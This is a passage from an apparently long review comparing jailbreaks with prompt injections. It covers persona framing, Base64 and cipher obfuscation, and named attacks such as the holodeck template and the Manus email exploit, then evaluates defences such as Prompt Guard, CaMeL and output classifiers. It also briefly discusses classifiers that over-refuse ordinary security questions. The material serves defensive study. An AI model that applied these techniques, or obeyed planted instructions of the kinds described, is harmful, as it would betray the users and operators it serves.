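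Restoring the missing difference at those tokens made the models refuse again, in some settings every time. But related changes, meant to undo only the scenario's effect, also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These internal directions therefore influence refusal in general and don't represent harm alone.

Ordinary personas can affect safety too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested 15 user-shared role prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded 14% of the time without a role, and adding one changed that rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. Giving Llama-2-7B, an older model, a conscientious persona raised the success rate of one automated attack by 4 points and another by 56, but left a third unchanged. A museum that gives its assistant a cheerful personality may therefore make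 it easier or harder to jailbreak, and would need to test it to find out which.

### What a persona adds to an injection

In an injection, the frame changes which task or rules seem to apply. The museum's rule about opening hours is still in the context when a visitor proposes a game, but the model may treat the game as a separate activity that the rule doesn't cover. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the model's usual setting as an assistant, which they say affects which instructions it follows as well as what it refuses. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not let role-play override higher-ranking instructions, so a model that follows the spec correctly would still decline to say BANANA.

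A role-play frame can help an attack only if the plain request might fail. Chowdhury and colleagues write that role-play in jailbreaks "can only reverse a refusal that exists", and the same limit applies to injections. If a plain request succeeds with probability p, adding a frame can raise that probability by at most 1 − p. A model with no system prompt will say BANANA when asked, so p is close to 1 and telling the model to play a parrot can add almost nothing.

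The table applies this reasoning to BANANA and to the email that asks an assistant to forward sales figures to a stranger.

| Request | Obstacle | What a frame could change |
|---|---|---|
| BANANA, from a model with no system prompt | None | Nothing |
| BANANA, from the museum's assistant | The museum's rule | Whether the rule seems to apply |
| Forwarding mail, when the agent mistakes the planted text for its user's | None | Nothing |
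| Forwarding mail, when the agent recognises the text as a stranger's | Training to ignore such text | Little, unless the frame also gives the text authority |
| Forwarding mail, when the agent has an instruction to ask first | That instruction | Whether the instruction seems to apply |
| Forwarding mail, when the software asks the user first | A check outside the model | Only what the agent tells the user |

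When the agent recognises that the text came from a stranger, the obstacle to the injection is who sent the request rather than the action requested. Telling the agent to play a pirate doesn't make the stranger its user or give it any particular reason to forward the figures.

Special modes and false environments are more useful here than characters because they can counter a specific safeguard. For example, the BrowseSafe template that forbids asking for confirmation also declares a special operating mode. A claim that the agent is in a test environment could make a risky command seem harmless, and some of the injections that Unit 42 found on live websites presented their requests as legitimate testing.

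A persona might also help an injection by making it look like a developer's instruction, since developers often begin a system prompt by telling the model who it is. Models partly judge a text's source by its style, so they could give the injection some of the developer's authority. This would be confusion about the source rather than an effect of the role-play itself, and nobody seems to have measured whether it happens.

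A role-play frame may also hurt the attack. Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request inside a jailbreak persona, which suggests that a model with enough training against a familiar frame can respond to the frame itself. An attacker who wants only the output BANANA could then fail by adding a frame to a request that might have worked without it.

### Evidence from injections and placement

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that provides the best recent evidence on injections. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The attackers controlled part of an email, file, web page or other outside source. They had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide that action from the user in its final reply.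 In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in each attempt. Framing the situation as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded in 3.7% of 9,263 attempts, close to the 4.3% for forged reasoning, the most successful strategy. Role-play did this well even though the target actions were mostly ordinary uses of the agent's tools. But an attempt used about four strategies on average, and people chose their own targets, so these figures don't show how much the role-play contributed.

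In the competition, a template that described the conversation as a simulation, a "holodeck" with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. One participant was responsible for all 63 successful attacks in this group. The frame suggested that the actions had no real consequences, and the control panel made the instructions look privileged. Damianakis and Psounis classify the template as both a simulation and text disguised as structured data. Much of its success may come from the disguise, but nobody has tested the simulation without it.

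Another group of attacks assigned the agent a fake ethical mode that governed how it should interpret its rules. These attacks worked in five scenarios on five models. They used a mode rather than a colourful character and, like the holodeck, fit the idea that a frame helps an injection most when it changes which instructions seem to apply.

The cleanest way to compare role-play in jailbreaks and injections would be to put the same persona text in a user message and in retrieved data, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest studies compare system prompts with user messages. In *Jailbroken*, which tested a persona called Evil Confidant on GPT-4, the persona failed on all 32 requests as a user message but succeeded on 53% as a system prompt.

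*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) made a similar comparison with 35 personas on two OpenAI models. For each position and set of harmful requests, the table gives the refusal rate with the persona that lowered it most.

| Position of the persona | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 47.5% | 34.5% | 93.7% | 92.0% |
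| Start of user message | 62.7% | 40.4% | 94.0% | 92.2% |
| End of user message | 84.8% | 50.5% | 95.6% | 97.7% |

Personas worked best in the system prompt and worst at the end of the user's message. The paper suggests this is because personas in training data usually appear in system prompts or near the start of a conversation. Position mattered much less on GPT-4o, because even the best persona left the refusal rate above 90%. If the pattern extends to retrieved text, a persona on the tourist office's page should be weaker than the same persona in the museum's chat box. This is an extrapolation, because a web page differs from a user message in role tag as well as position.

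A direct test would need four versions of each attack, placing it in the user's message and on the page, with and without the persona. If every version included the persona, the test couldn't separate the persona's effect from the advantage of speaking as the user. The test would also need requests that face different obstacles, because a persona that makes no difference to the BANANA request on a bare model might still help overcome the museum's rule or a trained refusal.

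## Encoding and other disguises of the text

Obfuscation changes the words of a request but keeps their meaning, unlike role-play framing, which leaves the request in plain words and changes the situation around it. A filter that looks for familiar phrases may miss the disguised text. Obfuscation can help both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but it can also make the attack fail, because the model has to work out what the text says before it can comply.

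### Kinds of obfuscation

Damianakis and Psounis divide obfuscation into eight techniques, which the table applies to the museum's assistant.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Character changes | Alters individual letters | The request contains misspellings or digits that look like letters |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text by a fixed rule | The request is in Base64 |
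| Language switching | Writes in another language | The request is in Welsh |
| Splitting | Breaks the text into pieces for the model to join | BAN and ANA appear in different places |
| Overload | Buries the text in other material | The request is somewhere in ten pages of filler |
| Rewording | Replaces telltale words | The request describes a long yellow fruit |
| Substitute syntax | Writes the instruction as code or data | The request is a line of a program that would print the word |
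| Meaningless strings | Adds characters found by automated search | Gibberish follows the request |

Disguised text usually belongs to another class as well, because it still contains a command, a persona or a false claim. Damianakis and Psounis therefore decode an attack before they classify the rest of it. They also distinguish a disguise from a task that involves one. They classify an instruction written in Welsh as obfuscation, but a request to translate a sentence that contains an instruction as instruction manipulation.

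Page styling that hides text from people, such as white letters on a white background, is delivery rather than obfuscation, because the model receives the same tokens as it would from visible text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number, includes some characters with no visible shape. An attacker can also use these to hide text from people, but this is obfuscation, because they produce different tokens from ordinary letters and the model has to recover the meaning from those tokens. A simple test is whether the model's input would change if someone retyped the text in ordinary visible letters. The web page that brought back Bing's Sydney persona both hid its instructions from visitors with tiny text and disguised them with lookalike characters.

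### How Base64 works

Programmers use Base64 to send images and other files through systems built for text, such as email. Base64 has no key, so anyone can decode it.

A computer stores each ordinary English letter as a byte, which is eight binary digits, or bits. Base64 takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six. Each group can have one of 64 values, and each value has its own character. A to Z represent 0 to 25, a to z represent 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 represent 52 to 61, and two symbols represent 62 and 63.

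Take the phrase "Say hello". Its first three bytes are S (83), a (97) and y (121):

01010011 01100001 01111001

In groups of six, the same bits are:

010100 110110 000101 111001

These groups have the values 20, 54, 5 and 57, which give the characters U, 2, F and 5. The next three bytes are a space, h and e, and they become IGhl. The last three, l, l and o, become bGxv. The whole phrase is therefore:

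U2F5IGhlbGxv

The encoding turns every three bytes into four characters, so nine characters have become twelve. *Jailbroken* mistakenly describes it as turning each byte into three characters.

A filter can't catch Base64 text just by adding the encoded form of each forbidden word to its list. The word "hello" on its own becomes aGVsbG8=, which doesn't match the end of the encoded phrase above because its letters fall into different groups of three. The filter would need several encoded versions of every word or would have to decode the text first.

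The model has no built-in decoder. It receives an encoded phrase as a series of unusual tokens and can understand it only if it has learned how those tokens correspond to ordinary text. Wei and colleagues argue in *Jailbroken* that large models learn this during pretraining.

### Two gaps and a condition

A disguise can exploit the gap between what a filter can read and what the model can read. Suppose the museum adds a guard classifier that blocks messages asking for fruit. If the classifier can't decode Base64, it may let an encoded request through to a model that can. A request for harmful content can get through the same way, so this gap matters to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Jailbroken* concludes that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that even skilled human reviewers may struggle with disguised text without help.

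The other gap is in the model's training. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, while safety training uses fewer and less varied examples. A model may therefore learn to follow requests in an unusual form without learning to refuse harmful ones in that form. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. It can also affect plainly worded requests, for example when the user asks for the answer in an unusual format.

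Mismatched generalisation matters mainly to jailbreaks, because it gets around refusals that come from safety training. Safety training does not make a model refuse a request for BANANA. Developers also train models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, and this training could have a similar gap. Damianakis and Psounis write that training against attacks includes few encoded or reworded examples. But in the multilingual study of instruction hierarchies, putting the instructions in different languages slightly helped models follow the higher-ranking one.

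Whichever gap the attacker uses, the model must decode the text and still treat it as an instruction. If there is also a filter, the probability of success is

P(success) = P(passes) × P(decodes | passes) × P(acts | passes, decodes)

Here "passes" means the text gets past the filter, "decodes" means the model recovers the text's meaning, and "acts" means the model follows the text's instructions. The vertical bar means "given that".

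An attack can fail at any of these steps. A weak model may produce nonsense because it can't decode the text. A stronger one may decode a harmful request and refuse it. The model may also treat the decoded text as information rather than as an instruction. If the tourist office's page contains the BANANA request in Base64, the assistant could decode it and tell the visitor about the strange message without following it.

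With a heavier disguise, the text is usually more likely to pass the filter, but the model is less likely to be able to read it. Studies often measure only one of the three probabilities, so their success rates can differ widely without contradicting one another.

### Base64 on the models of 2023

*Jailbroken* tested Base64 on the same 32 harmful requests as its role-play prompts. The researchers read and labelled each reply as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The unclear category included replies from models that hadn't understood the request, so some decoding failures were counted separately from refusals.

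GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the plain requests, and Claude v1.3 answered none of them. Encoding the requests in Base64 raised these rates to 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. Claude's resistance to the popular role-play prompts did not extend to encoded text.

These figures come from a version in which the model also had to write its answer in Base64. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 answered 9% of the time and Claude never did. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written. A reply that begins in Base64 doesn't resemble the refusals the model learned in training.

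The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests. Another 91% of its replies were unclear rather than refusals, and in one example it said that it couldn't understand the message. A simple cipher that shifts letters through the alphabet had a similar effect on the stronger models, making 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's unclear. In these cases, the attacks failed mainly because the models couldn't read the requests.

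Wei and colleagues concluded that greater capability can create new vulnerabilities. They suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow the letter-shifting cipher that GPT-4 could not, and that developers would have to extend safety training to each new form of text a model learned to read.

They also combined Base64 with techniques based on competing objectives, such as rules that discourage refusals. One combination succeeded on 56% of the requests with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude, a much higher rate than Base64 alone achieved. These combinations did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't interpret such complex inputs.

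The evidence for mismatched generalisation is still indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so the researchers could not check how much encoded text the safety training included. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the idea part of a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea with combined attacks, on the theory that techniques a model can resist separately may succeed together. A more direct test would train otherwise identical models with different amounts of encoded text in their safety training.

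### Ciphers, rare languages and useless answers

Other early researchers tried ciphers and languages with little text online. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that a team from Tencent demonstrated cipher attacks on older models through the chat interface and concluded that ciphers absent from the pretraining data could not work. One would expect this if attackers can use only forms of writing that the model learned during pretraining.

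The best-known claim about rare languages came from Yong and colleagues, who reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 after translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic. Their example showed only the beginning of an answer that seemed to give dangerous instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and looked at complete answers. They found that GPT-4 had not refused, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

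StrongREJECT, the benchmark they built in response, includes a way to score how useful an answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while "specific" and "convincing" each range from 0 to 1. An incoherent answer can therefore score 0, the same as a refusal.

Scores depend heavily on the scoring method. Human judges rated 1,361 replies from four models on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that only searched for refusal phrases rated them 0.48 too high on average, while the StrongREJECT formula was only about 0.01 too high. *Jailbroken* did not score quality, but it reports the impression that the answers obtained were often informative and accurate.

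Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks made models less capable. An ordinary model's low score on harmful requests might reflect reluctance instead, so they ran two experiments in which the model had no reason to refuse. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. Any drop in quality therefore had to come from the jailbreaks. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that had produced the fewest refusals in other models tended to lower quality the most.

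The researchers noticed this problem particularly with unusual encodings when reading the replies, but the correlations covered jailbreaks of every kind. The correlations may also be partly an artefact of measuring refusals by searching for typical phrases. A jailbreak that confuses a model will produce garbled replies without these phrases, so it will appear to overcome refusals and to lower quality at the same time.

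### Whether stronger models are more exposed

More capable models seem harder to jailbreak in general, as *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found when it had language models attack one another in over 600 pairings. Success depended largely on how the attacker's capability compared with the target's. But these results combine several kinds of attack, so they don't show how well the models handled disguised text.

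For disguised text, the clearest recent finding is that stronger models lose less of their ability when they have to decode it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on biology questions. They asked each question plainly and then in the form of 28 jailbreaks, of which 19 used ciphers. The questions were harmless, so the researchers could measure what the jailbreaks did to the models' performance without refusals getting in the way. They call this loss of ability the "jailbreak tax". If A₀ is a model's accuracy on the plain questions and A₁ is its accuracy with a jailbreak, the relative loss is

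(A₀ − A₁) / A₀

The researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

Most of the performance loss from jailbreaks without ciphers disappeared between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up. The loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. This supports the explanation that weaker models fail mainly because they can't decode the question.

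Even strong models lost some performance. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that added more tokens to the input reduced performance more. They suggest that decoding a complicated disguise leaves a model less capacity for solving a difficult problem, but they did not test this. An earlier study they discuss found that models could translate a cipher accurately but still struggled to reason in it. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, so the loss may be greater on long tasks than on single questions.

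Poor answers are therefore less reliable protection than they were in 2024, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on them. But the 7.7% loss was measured on harmless questions in one family of models, so it doesn't mean that 92% of disguised harmful requests would succeed. Most of the jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers.

Better decoding can also help a model refuse. In Rivasseau's tests, older models answered disguised text with gibberish, while newer ones could follow it. Models that reasoned before answering, however, restated harmful requests in plain English and still refused them. Restating a request may put it back into a form that safety training covers. If so, stronger models will be confused by disguised text less often, but may also recognise more of the harmful requests they decode. A classifier that receives only the disguised text does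 not benefit from the model's decoding.

Current evidence confirms part of the prediction in *Jailbroken*. Newer models can read more disguises, which gives attackers more forms to try. The models don't necessarily comply more often, because their training and reasoning have changed too. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to give models of different strengths the same harmful requests in plain and disguised form, then report decoding failures, refusals and useful answers separately.

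### When an agent's tools do the decoding

An injection attacker often needs much less from the model than a jailbreaker does. One word or a single tool call may be enough, so an injection can still work with a disguise that would spoil a long technical answer. The disguise mainly helps the attacker get past filters, which is consistent with how common obfuscation was in LLMail-Inject.

An agent with tools may not have to decode the text itself. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a 2026 case in which the security researchers Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that could read its user's Gmail. Their first email contained a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user that it was malicious. But according to Salt Labs, the agent had started to follow the instruction before a security mechanism stopped it. The researchers wondered what would happen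 if the mechanism didn't recognise the danger in time.

Salt Labs tried several disguises and eventually found one that worked, an obscure way of writing program code. Manus apparently tried to decode the email's contents for display, but in doing so it ran the code, a simple test statement, on a server and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

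A model can decode a Base64 command and then refuse to carry it out. In the Manus case, the agent's tools decoded the text by running it, so the agent had no chance to refuse. The agent may even have been trying to treat the email as data. If so, Damianakis and Psounis's definition of prompt injection would exclude the attack, though the result for the user was the same, since a stranger's email had caused code to run.

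### What AttackEval's success rates count

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) reports that obfuscation was the most successful of ten kinds of injection, with a 76% success rate against the strongest defence tested. The target was a simulation of an email assistant that ran on fixed rules, and an attack counted as successful if it got past the filter. No language model received the disguised commands, so the figure doesn't measure how often models would obey them.

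The formula for the success rate is

ASR = (number of prompts that pass the filter) / (number of prompts)

AttackEval used 25 prompts of each kind, so 76% means 19 disguised prompts passed. With no filter, every kind of attack scored 100%, including ones a real model might have ignored. AttackEval therefore estimates only P(passes) and gives no evidence that a model would decode the text or act on it.

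Only 6 of the 25 open commands to override earlier instructions passed the strongest filter, compared with 19 disguised prompts. The comparison is small and covers only these particular filters, but the difference is large and fits the idea that filters have trouble with text they can't read.

The strongest filter let through 19 disguised prompts, while the second-strongest let through 18. Wang attributes this to the strongest filter's reliance on understanding the text's meaning. But the result is still hard to explain, because the strongest filter is supposed to include all the checks in the weaker one, and adding a check should never let more prompts through.

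AttackEval's highest figure, 97.6%, is for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation, which had a 44% success rate by itself. Wang calculated this figure from the separate rates instead of counting how many combined prompts passed. If P₁ and P₂ are the two rates, the formula is

P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂ + ε

The last term, ε, is a bonus of between 0.04 and 0.14 for how well the two techniques are supposed to complement each other. The calculation for this pair is approximately

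0.76 + 0.44 − 0.334 + 0.11 = 0.976

Without the bonus, the result would be about 87%. The first three terms give the probability that at least one of two independent attempts passes, but a combined attack is a single prompt, and a filter can block it because of either part. If the prompt had to pass two independent checks, one for each technique, the probability would be 0.76 × 0.44, or about 33%. If the disguise hid the emotional appeal from the filter, the rate could stay close to 76%. Only a test of the combined prompts could show which estimate is closest.

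## Whether one defence can serve against both

One defence can partly protect against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, because they share most of their constructions. Some filters catch personas and override commands wherever they appear, but a filter that checks only the wording can't determine whether an ordinary request came from someone entitled to make it.

### The argument from shared techniques

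The argument for a shared defence has three premises:

1. Attackers use the same constructions in jailbreaks and injections.
2. Defences respond to an attack's construction.
3. Nothing else about the attack affects how a defence should treat it.

There is good evidence that jailbreaks and prompt injections are constructed in the same ways, although attackers use these constructions in different proportions. It is less clear that defences respond to how an attack is constructed. Some do, but others examine the content of the reply or the action an agent is about to take.

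A defence against injection has to take the source of a request into account, because the same request to forward an email is legitimate if it comes from the assistant's owner and an attack if it comes from a web page. By contrast, if a developer has trained a model to refuse certain content, the model should refuse it whoever asks.

The right response can differ too. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, point out, a model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse. An agent that reads a planted instruction has to ignore it and still finish the user's task, often with information from the same page or email. When they train agents, they score each attacked run as

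r = U × (1 − A)

Here U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. An agent that stops work as soon as it sees something suspicious scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. If the museum's assistant finds the BANANA request on the tourist office's page, it should still tell the visitor whether the museum opens on Monday.

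This contrast applies only to indirect injections. When a visitor types the BANANA request into the chat box, the assistant can refuse because it has no other task to finish. Whether refusal is enough therefore depends on whether the attacker is the user or an outsider.

### Guard classifiers on the input

Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* is a small classifier that developers can run on text before the main model reads it. It labels text as benign, an injection or a jailbreak. The jailbreak label covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. Meta's example is a command to ignore the model's instructions and reveal its system prompt, and Damianakis and Psounis would call that an injection. The injection label covers commands that seem out of place, such as a line on a website asking for one product to come first in every recommendation. The labels therefore separate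 blatant attacks from text that is suspicious mainly because of where it appears.

Meta recommends a different filter for each source of text. If P(J) and P(I) are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the jailbreak and injection labels, the scores are:

score for a user's message = P(J)

score for third-party text = P(I) + P(J)

One classifier can defend against both attacks, but the application has to specify where the text came from. Users are supposed to give the model commands, so the filter for their messages flags only explicit attacks. Web pages and tool outputs normally contain no commands to a model, so either a jailbreak or an injection label counts against them. An injection that uses a jailbreak technique gets the jailbreak label.

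Meta published these error rates:

| Test set | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks similar to the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections similar to the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks from an unfamiliar dataset | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| The same jailbreaks in eight languages | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Difficult indirect injections from an unfamiliar dataset | 71.4% | 1.0% |

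The classifier missed far more of the unfamiliar injections than of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, but it also flagged fewer harmless texts in the injection test. A lower threshold would have caught more injections but also raised more false alarms. Meta also reports the area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless texts across all thresholds. It was 0.975 for the unfamiliar jailbreaks and 0.966 for the injections, so the real difference is probably smaller than the difference in detection rates.

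False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. The web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found about one injection per 100,000 addresses. At that frequency, a filter with the error rates in the last row would flag about 1,400 harmless pages for every injection it caught. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms than Meta's harmless test documents, which resembled the ones with injections, but most of the pages the filter flagged would still be harmless.

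The next version, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, has no injection label because Meta found that category "too broad to be useful". It labels a text malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. This is close to a shared defence, since it covers both a DAN prompt in a chat and an override command on a web page.

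It also performs much better than the first version. On a private set of English jailbreaks, it caught 97.5% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, while the first version caught 21.2%. On AgentDojo, it prevented 81.2% of attacks at a threshold that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, compared with 67.6% for the first version.

But a polite email asking for the latest sales figures and a harmful question in plain words both fall outside the new definition, because neither explicitly overrides anything. Meta observes that complicated jailbreaks such as DAN tend to be easier for its classifier to detect. A request that looks ordinary therefore gives the filter much less to detect than an elaborate construction needed to get past safety training.

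He and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Prompt Guard on injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. No injection that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions succeeded. Injections presented as an "important message" from the user succeeded 20.0% of the time, down from 27.4% without the filter. Those that imitated descriptions of the agent's tools succeeded 31.2% of the time, down from 41.9%.

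The filter also made the agent less useful, because it discarded the whole of any document it flagged. Prompt Guard reduced the success rate of injections that imitated the chat template from 46.2% to 0.2%, but the agent completed the user's task in only 16.2% of these runs, compared with 31.9% without protection. Legitimate users lose nothing when a filter blocks a jailbreaker's message, but they lose any information they needed from an email it blocks.

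Microsoft offers two filters called Prompt Shields, one for users' messages and one for documents. The filter for messages used to be called Jailbreak risk detection, but it covers attempts to bypass either system instructions or safety training, so it is meant to catch direct injections too. Microsoft lists four kinds of attack that it targets: attempts to change the rules, fake conversations, role-play and encoding.

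The same four appear in the list for documents, which supports the claim that jailbreaks and injections share constructions. The document list also has six categories based on what a planted command is meant to achieve. They cover manipulated information, access to systems, theft or deletion of data, disruption of the service, fraud and malware. In Microsoft's example, a document contains a request to publish a post on the company blog announcing a security breach. The request has no persona or disguise, so a filter has to recognise it from its purpose and location. Even a filter that does this may not catch an agent data injection, which contains no command.

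Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates for either filter, so it doesn't show whether they detect role-play or encoding equally well in messages and documents. Giarrusso and colleagues' test of GPT-5 doesn't settle this either, because it covered only jailbreaks.

Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, an optional feature that converts documents to Base64 before the main model reads them, marking the text as coming from a less trusted source. The conversion makes documents longer, and the model sometimes mentions the encoding to users who didn't ask about it. Spotlighting applies only to documents, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks that users type.

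### Checking the output

An output classifier, such as the one in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, checks the model's reply instead of the input. A persona, a cipher and forged reasoning look different in the input, but if all three produce the same dangerous answer, the classifier can block it each time. The classifier has to be able to read the answer, though, so an attack that makes the model reply in Base64 could get past it.

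An output classifier checks what the model produces, regardless of how the attack arrived, so it can also stop an injection that aims at refused content. But most injections have other aims. An injection might make the model print a harmless word such as BANANA, or make an agent forward an email, and the command to forward it looks the same whether the user or a stranger asked for it. To catch the forwarded email, the classifier would also need the user's request as input. It would then be testing whether the agent was doing the right task, which is different from testing for harmful content.

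These classifiers can block legitimate requests too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false-positive rate. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. A wider margin makes sense if a single harmful answer could do great damage, but it presumably also causes refusals for some people with ordinary security questions.

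### Limiting what an agent can do

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, protects an agent by controlling which actions it can take. CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a language like Python, without seeing any untrusted text. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no access to tools.

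When a visitor asks whether the museum opens on Monday, the privileged model might plan to fetch the tourist office's page, look up Monday's date and compare the result with the opening hours. If the page tells the assistant to email the visitor's details to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't send an email or add that step to the plan. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it should work just as well when the planted command is in Base64 or includes a persona.

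Planted text can still affect the information the quarantined model extracts. If the page falsely lists Monday as a day when museums close, the assistant could follow its plan exactly and give the visitor the wrong answer. CaMeL therefore protects better against unauthorised actions than against false information.

The design also does nothing specific to stop jailbreaks, because it takes its plan from the user's request and treats that request as trusted. If the user asks for dangerous instructions, the agent has to rely on the model's safety training or a separate classifier to stop the answer. An output classifier has roughly the opposite strengths, since it can block dangerous instructions but not a harmless-looking action that the user never requested.

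He and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen3-4B. The table shows averages over five kinds of prewritten injection, with 420 pairs of user and attacker tasks for each kind. The final column comes from 97 ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Successful injections | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
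| User's request repeated after untrusted text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections, but the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks. He et al. explain that the design can block legitimate actions that depend on what the agent reads. For example, if a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the privileged model can't write a complete plan until the email has been read.

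These figures are probably a poor guide to how CaMeL would perform with a much stronger model. He et al. were testing it against a method of their own, and a model with only 4 billion parameters may write poor plans. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is about twice as large, CaMeL reduced successful injections from 13.5% to 1.3%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

### Training against one attack

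Safety training and adversarial training change the main model itself, so training it against injections might also help it resist jailbreaks. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model only against injections and another only against jailbreaks, then trying both attacks on each copy and on a third with neither kind of training.

The closest evidence comes from *IH-Challenge*, in which training a model to rank sources of instructions also made it refuse harmful requests more often when the system prompt contained a safety policy.

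Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Developers can therefore get some protection against harmful requests from a model's willingness to follow trusted instructions. Training a model to refuse dangerous content doesn't obviously protect it against prompt injections, because that training gives it no reason to reject a stranger's request for sales figures.

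OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to generate jailbreaks for testing and to train the model against injections. But OpenAI also trained the model against jailbreaks, so these results can't show whether training against one attack also helped against the other.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are a reason not to assume that a model that resists prompt injections will also resist jailbreaks. The model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reported. But in tests as a coding and computer-use agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, since many malicious requests don't involve one. Still, a model can evidently resist injections well and be too willing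 to help a malicious user.

### When more attacks don't help

Developers often collect injections that worked and train agents to resist them. He et al. tested whether a tool that finds more successful attacks also provides better training. They compared two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train an attack model to write injections. The attack model gets a reward when an injection works, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

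Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of them and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks neither had seen. They recorded the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

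The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse, with a highest rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. The last column shows the results with a third attack tool, which they built as part of PIPETTE.

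| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
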